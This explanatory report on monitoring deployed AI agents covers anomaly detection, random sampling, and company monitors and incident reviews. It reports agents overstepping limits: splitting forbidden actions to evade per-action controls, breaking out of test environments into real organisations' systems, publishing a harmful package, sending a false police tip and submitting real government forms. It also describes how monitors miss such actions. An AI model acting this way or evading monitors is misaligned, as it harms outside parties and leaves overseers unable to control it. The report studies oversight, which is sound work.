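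Verdicts can even hide misbehaviour that used to rank high. After the analyst dismissed the night-time backup, the detector gave less weight to the time of day. A theft that is unusual only because it happens at 3 a.m. will now rank lower. If it drops out of the sessions the analyst reads, no later verdict will restore the weight.

Feedback can raise the rank of low-scoring sessions that resemble a known case, which is how the random forest found attacks that the unsupervised detectors had missed. It does not help with kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has found yet. Das and colleagues note that an adversary who imitates normal records is hidden among them, and that no statistical method solves this, so the designer has to find features that distinguish the adversary's records from normal ones.

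Reading some sessions at random gives every session a chance of review. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions a day, and the reviewer reads the top 90 and a random 10 of the other 9,910. Each random session stands for 991, so if the reviewer finds $a$ cases at the top and $b$ in the random sample, an unbiased estimate of the day's total is

$$a + 991\,b.$$

A single find in the random sample adds 991 to the estimate, so it is useful only as an average over many days. How soon the random sample reveals hidden misbehaviour depends on how common it is:

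| Share of low-scoring sessions with misbehaviour | Days until ten random reviews a day have a 95% chance of finding a case |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6 |
| 1% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 300 |
| 20 in a million | about 15,000 (41 years) |

An analyst who read only the top 100 users each day would never find these cases. But ten random reviews a day leave time for ten fewer users from the top of the list. In the results of Veeramachaneni and colleagues, the system found 143 attacks when the analyst read 100 users a day and 71 when the analyst read 50. At that rate, reading ten fewer top-ranked users a day would have missed about 14 attacks in 12 weeks. The 840 random reviews in their place would have found 0.5 attacks on average. If they had found none, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.36% for the share of attackers among the unread users, about six times the true share.

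Random review is therefore unlikely to catch rare attackers, but it works well for finding faults that affect many sessions without making them look unusual. Such faults are most likely just after a change to an agent's model or instructions. An operator could read the 100 top-ranked sessions on ordinary days and 59 random sessions from each new version. Those 59 give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one session in 20.

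## Monitoring of deployed agents and reviews of incidents

People can read only a tiny share of what a company's agents do, so companies with many agents use language models to monitor them. Almost all the figures below come from the companies that run these monitors, which also decide which results to publish.

### Reading only the unusual sessions

Google offers a monitor called Agent Anomaly Detection to companies that run agents on its cloud. It is in private preview, so a company has to apply for access. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers:

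1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the sessions and pick out the outliers.
2. A reviewing model reads the outliers and explains its verdict on each.
3. A further analysis examines single tool calls and their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session may contain no errors or explicit policy violations, but the outlier scan flags it because it contains so many similar calls. The reviewing model then classifies the exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user, and assigns it critical severity and a probability of 95%.

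The calls would look the same whether the user was a competitor or an employee doing a stocktake. If the 95% is accurate, about 19 in 20 such findings are real. Google's documentation gives no precision, recall or false positive rate, so customers cannot judge the figure. Google plans to let customers write their own rules and test them on past traffic. That would show how many sessions a rule flags, but customers would still need labels to know how many of those alerts were real.

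The reviewing model reads only what the outlier scan passes on. If an agent emails one customer's record to the wrong address in a session with the usual number of calls, the scan may not pass that session on for review.

Google's monitor also needs the full text of prompts and responses, which the OpenTelemetry standard leaves out by default. The monitor analyses sessions outside the live workflow, so it does not slow the agent down, but it cannot stop the request it is analysing. An application can use a finding to block later tool calls.

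### Reading nearly every session

OpenAI chose a more expensive design for its internal coding agents. A reviewing model reads nearly every session, including the tool calls and the agent's written reasoning, and rates the severity of any misbehaviour. According to figures that OpenAI gave in March 2026, reported by IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff had deliberately provoked misbehaviour to test the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

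If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The false positive rate for these alerts was therefore at most 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the 5.6% that *StepShield* measured for its reviewing model. The alerts came to about seven a day, so a reviewing model can run on a very large log and still raise few enough alerts for people to read them all.

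The number of alerts does not measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's best evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. But employees report only what they notice, and misbehaviour that is obvious to a person is probably easier for a model to detect too. The miss rate is also uncertain if there were few reports. If there were 20 and the monitor caught them all, the upper 95% confidence bound on its miss rate for such cases would still be 14%.

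The absence of alerts at the highest level has the same limitation. By the rule of three, such alerts occur in at most about one session in 6.7 million. This is also an upper bound on how often scheming occurs only if the monitor would detect it.

Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's safety documentation. A completion is a single response from the model, and a session can contain hundreds. If a session has 100 completions and 0.01% of completions involve misbehaviour, the base rate per session could be anywhere from 0.01%, if the misbehaviour fills whole sessions, to 1%, if each instance occurs in a different session.

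### Judging by what is usual or by what is allowed

Google's outlier scan judges a session by how unusual it is, and OpenAI's monitor judges whether the agent stayed within its instructions and other limits. The two standards disagree about sessions that are usual but forbidden, or unusual but allowed:

| | Usual | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | The agent sends its daily sales report | The agent exports a whole year's sales for the first time |
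| **Forbidden** | The agent skips a required test in every session | The agent sends the sales data to a stranger |

A detector with a baseline flags unusual sessions, and a reviewing model given the agent's instructions flags sessions that violate them. Google's design reports only sessions flagged by both. This should reduce false alarms about legitimate new behaviour, but it misses misbehaviour that has become routine.

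The case for a baseline is that it costs little to run and that nobody can write instructions for every situation. In the catalogue example, the agent may have broken no explicit rule, yet the pattern of calls was strange enough to deserve a look. Instructions had a similar gap when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police during a test. As Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports, the model's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms. (A baseline might not have helped in that case either. The test used randomly chosen web pages, so almost every session would have looked new.)

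A reviewing model that judges actions by the agent's instructions needs no history, so it can start on the first day of a new version. The instructions also do not drift as behaviour changes. Several Claude models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. If enough sessions did this, a baseline built from them would include it as normal.

An agent's instructions can conflict. In one internal test, OpenAI told an agent to post its results only in a staff chat. The agent instead followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, which directed participants to post results on a public site. A reviewing model has to identify which instruction takes priority, and it has to process far more text than a detector that counts tool calls.

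### From single actions to whole sessions

That test was one of the incidents that led OpenAI to change how it monitors agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In the benchmark test, it spent an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access.

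Many of the existing controls checked each action separately, then allowed it, blocked it or asked the user for approval. In another session, the agent got past such a control by splitting a forbidden action into steps that the control did not recognise. This is a collective anomaly because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The agent wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was avoiding the control, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had clear evidence of the evasion.

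OpenAI paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the agent continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI gives no counts, and the replays did not always reproduce the misbehaviour. Its engineers had also studied these failures before designing the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI has observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but some may have gone undetected.

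False alarms can accumulate when a monitor checks a long session repeatedly. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how common they were.

To catch harm that an agent spreads over many sessions, a monitor would have to compare sessions from the same agent or user.

### Searching old records for intrusions

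A company can also search its old records for misbehaviour that no monitor flagged at the time. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 sessions in which Claude could have had internet access. The sessions came from tests of hacking ability, such as breaking into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open in some exercises.

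In six of the sessions, models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of these sessions made up one incident, involving a company with much the same name as the fictional target. The other two sessions each led to a separate incident, making three in all.

The search had missed a batch of records. Anthropic explains in a later report that it had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant sessions. Staff found the missing batch in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The error arose in the search, before anybody judged a session.

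Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. At the 0.6 seconds per session that Advani measured for a reviewing model, one model would take about two months to review 9.2 million records and nine years to review 481 million. Many copies can work in parallel, but these records may be much longer than Advani's.

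The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if the four were a random sample of all such intrusions, a search that found them all could still have a recall as low as 47%, and they were not random, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The automatic scan would also have missed any misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access.

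### Would the monitors have caught them?

Anthropic ran its existing monitors on the records of the first three incidents. One monitor, called auto mode, checks each action before the agent takes it. Another reviews sessions afterwards, and Anthropic tried it with and without the model's written reasoning. The table shows the share of actions that each would have blocked or flagged:

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
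|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later review, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Caught, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |
| Later review, without the reasoning | About 50% | – | No flags on tool calls or results |

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Its reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the reviewing model treated this as true and classified the actions as permissible. When the reasoning was removed, the reviewing model flagged about half of the actions. In the internal research model's session, removing the reasoning would have made the review less likely to flag the harm, because the tool calls alone did not reveal any. A company could run the review both with and without the reasoning and read whatever either version flags, though this would produce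 more false alarms.

Auto mode did poorly on the internal research model because that session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which Anthropic had instructed auto mode not to block. Judging by instructions failed here because they allowed hacking and did not say which systems the model could attack.

All the percentages come from sessions with misbehaviour, and they are hard to interpret without the same percentages for normal sessions. For example, Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks flagged over 40% of turns in all three incidents, but they also react to the opening instructions of any such exercise. They would stop legitimate exercises too, so Anthropic does not use them in these tests.

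After the incidents, Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and reports that it catches these behaviours reliably. As with OpenAI's replays, the designers already knew which behaviours to look for.

### Two verdicts on the same records

In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that two of the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that the models had been reckless. Someone labelling these sessions might therefore have called them accidents in July and misbehaviour in September.

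What changed the verdict was mostly a set of experiments. Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points in the old sessions and changed the evidence in front of them. For Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, the results were:

| Evidence added to the session | Replays in which the model continued to engage with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
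| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model that access was prohibited | 0% |

These results suggest that the model was little affected by whether the company was real but did respond to signs that it lacked permission. With the notice in place, almost all of the remaining activity was limited to reading data. By contrast, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

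These experiments can help reviewers judge intent because they test what an agent would have done if the facts had been different, which an ordinary log cannot show. However, they require access to the model and many replays of each session, so they are practical for a handful of serious incidents but not for thousands of alerts.

Reviewers also sometimes dismiss correct flags as false positives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened when its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the tasks on which models practise. Some flawed environments therefore stayed in use longer than they should have. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers recognise every real case they read, which is evidently too optimistic.

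### How long the cases went unnoticed

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases that it considers much less serious, including the false police tip. According to the police account in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

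| Case | Date | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Six to eight months |
| Earliest of the three intrusions disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Anthropic began its July search on a Thursday and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. They had gone undetected for months because Anthropic had not looked for them. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of sessions afterwards. A random sample of 1% of sessions would have had a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven sessions in which models broke into real systems, and a 10% sample would have had a 52% chance.

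The delays in the table probably understate how long misbehaviour goes unnoticed, because they include only cases that somebody has found. An intrusion that began in January and is still undiscovered would already have gone unnoticed for longer than any of them.

An unsupervised detector might not have found the intrusions much sooner. Scanning networks and guessing passwords are normal in a hacking exercise, so many of the models' actions would not have stood out. Contact with the public internet would have stood out if earlier sessions contained none, but models had reached it from these exercises since at least January. A detector trained on recent sessions might therefore have classed such contact as normal. A fixed rule that a sealed test must never reach a public address would have avoided this problem without requiring anyone to judge the model's intentions.

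### Why the cases do not give a rate for ordinary use

The apparent frequency of misbehaviour depends heavily on which sessions one counts:

| Sessions counted | Share with misbehaviour | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's July search | 6 of 141,006 | 43 |
| All records in the wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 0.015 |
| Simulated hacking tests designed to provoke Mythos 5 | 82% | 820,000 |

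The first two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although they describe nearly the same incidents. The wider search included a huge number of records from tasks with little opportunity for an intrusion, and some of its records are logs of helper agents rather than whole sessions. The third rate covers a broader range of harmful actions in a simulation, where an automated tester was trying to provoke them on a task that the model could not complete within the rules.

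Even the rate in the first row is uncertain. Four of its six sessions were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so they are not independent. Counting incidents instead gives three in 141,006, or 21 per million, close to the base rate of 20 per million used in earlier examples. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 62 per million. All three came from exercises built by one outside partner, and another partner's exercises might have produced none.

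None of these figures measures the rate in ordinary use. The models in the hacking tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. They had instructions to break into a system and false information about internet access, and in several cases they could not reach the intended target. Few customers create all these conditions at once. Anthropic considers such intrusions unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible for attacks on this scale.

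The October cases are closer to everyday work. In one, a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 when the model found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. In another, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead, several times in the same evaluation. Agents can therefore work around obstacles even when nobody has asked them to attack anything. But these cases do not give a rate either without a count of the sessions that involved such obstacles.

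### Evidence from outside the companies

The people affected by these incidents rarely discovered them. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. The software registry automatically removed the harmful package after about an hour, and the police website marked the false tip as spam. Those defences limited the harm, but Anthropic learned what its models had done from its own later searches.

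Outsiders have found some cases themselves. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research lab Transluce recorded agents, presumably OpenAI's, trying and failing to carry out a simple attack on the US Department of Education's website. Outsiders can observe only what reaches public systems, so they cannot check a company's false positive rate or its count of internal alerts.

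SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that METR has wide-ranging access to Anthropic's records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and that its investigation covers all four intrusions. Anthropic's agreement also lets METR examine sessions from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for cases that the company's own searches missed.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the US government now also requires AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. A company that searches less has less to report under such rules, because it can notify people only of incidents it knows about. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* made the latter point about earlier reporting rules, and noted that few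 other developers could carry out a search as large as Anthropic's.
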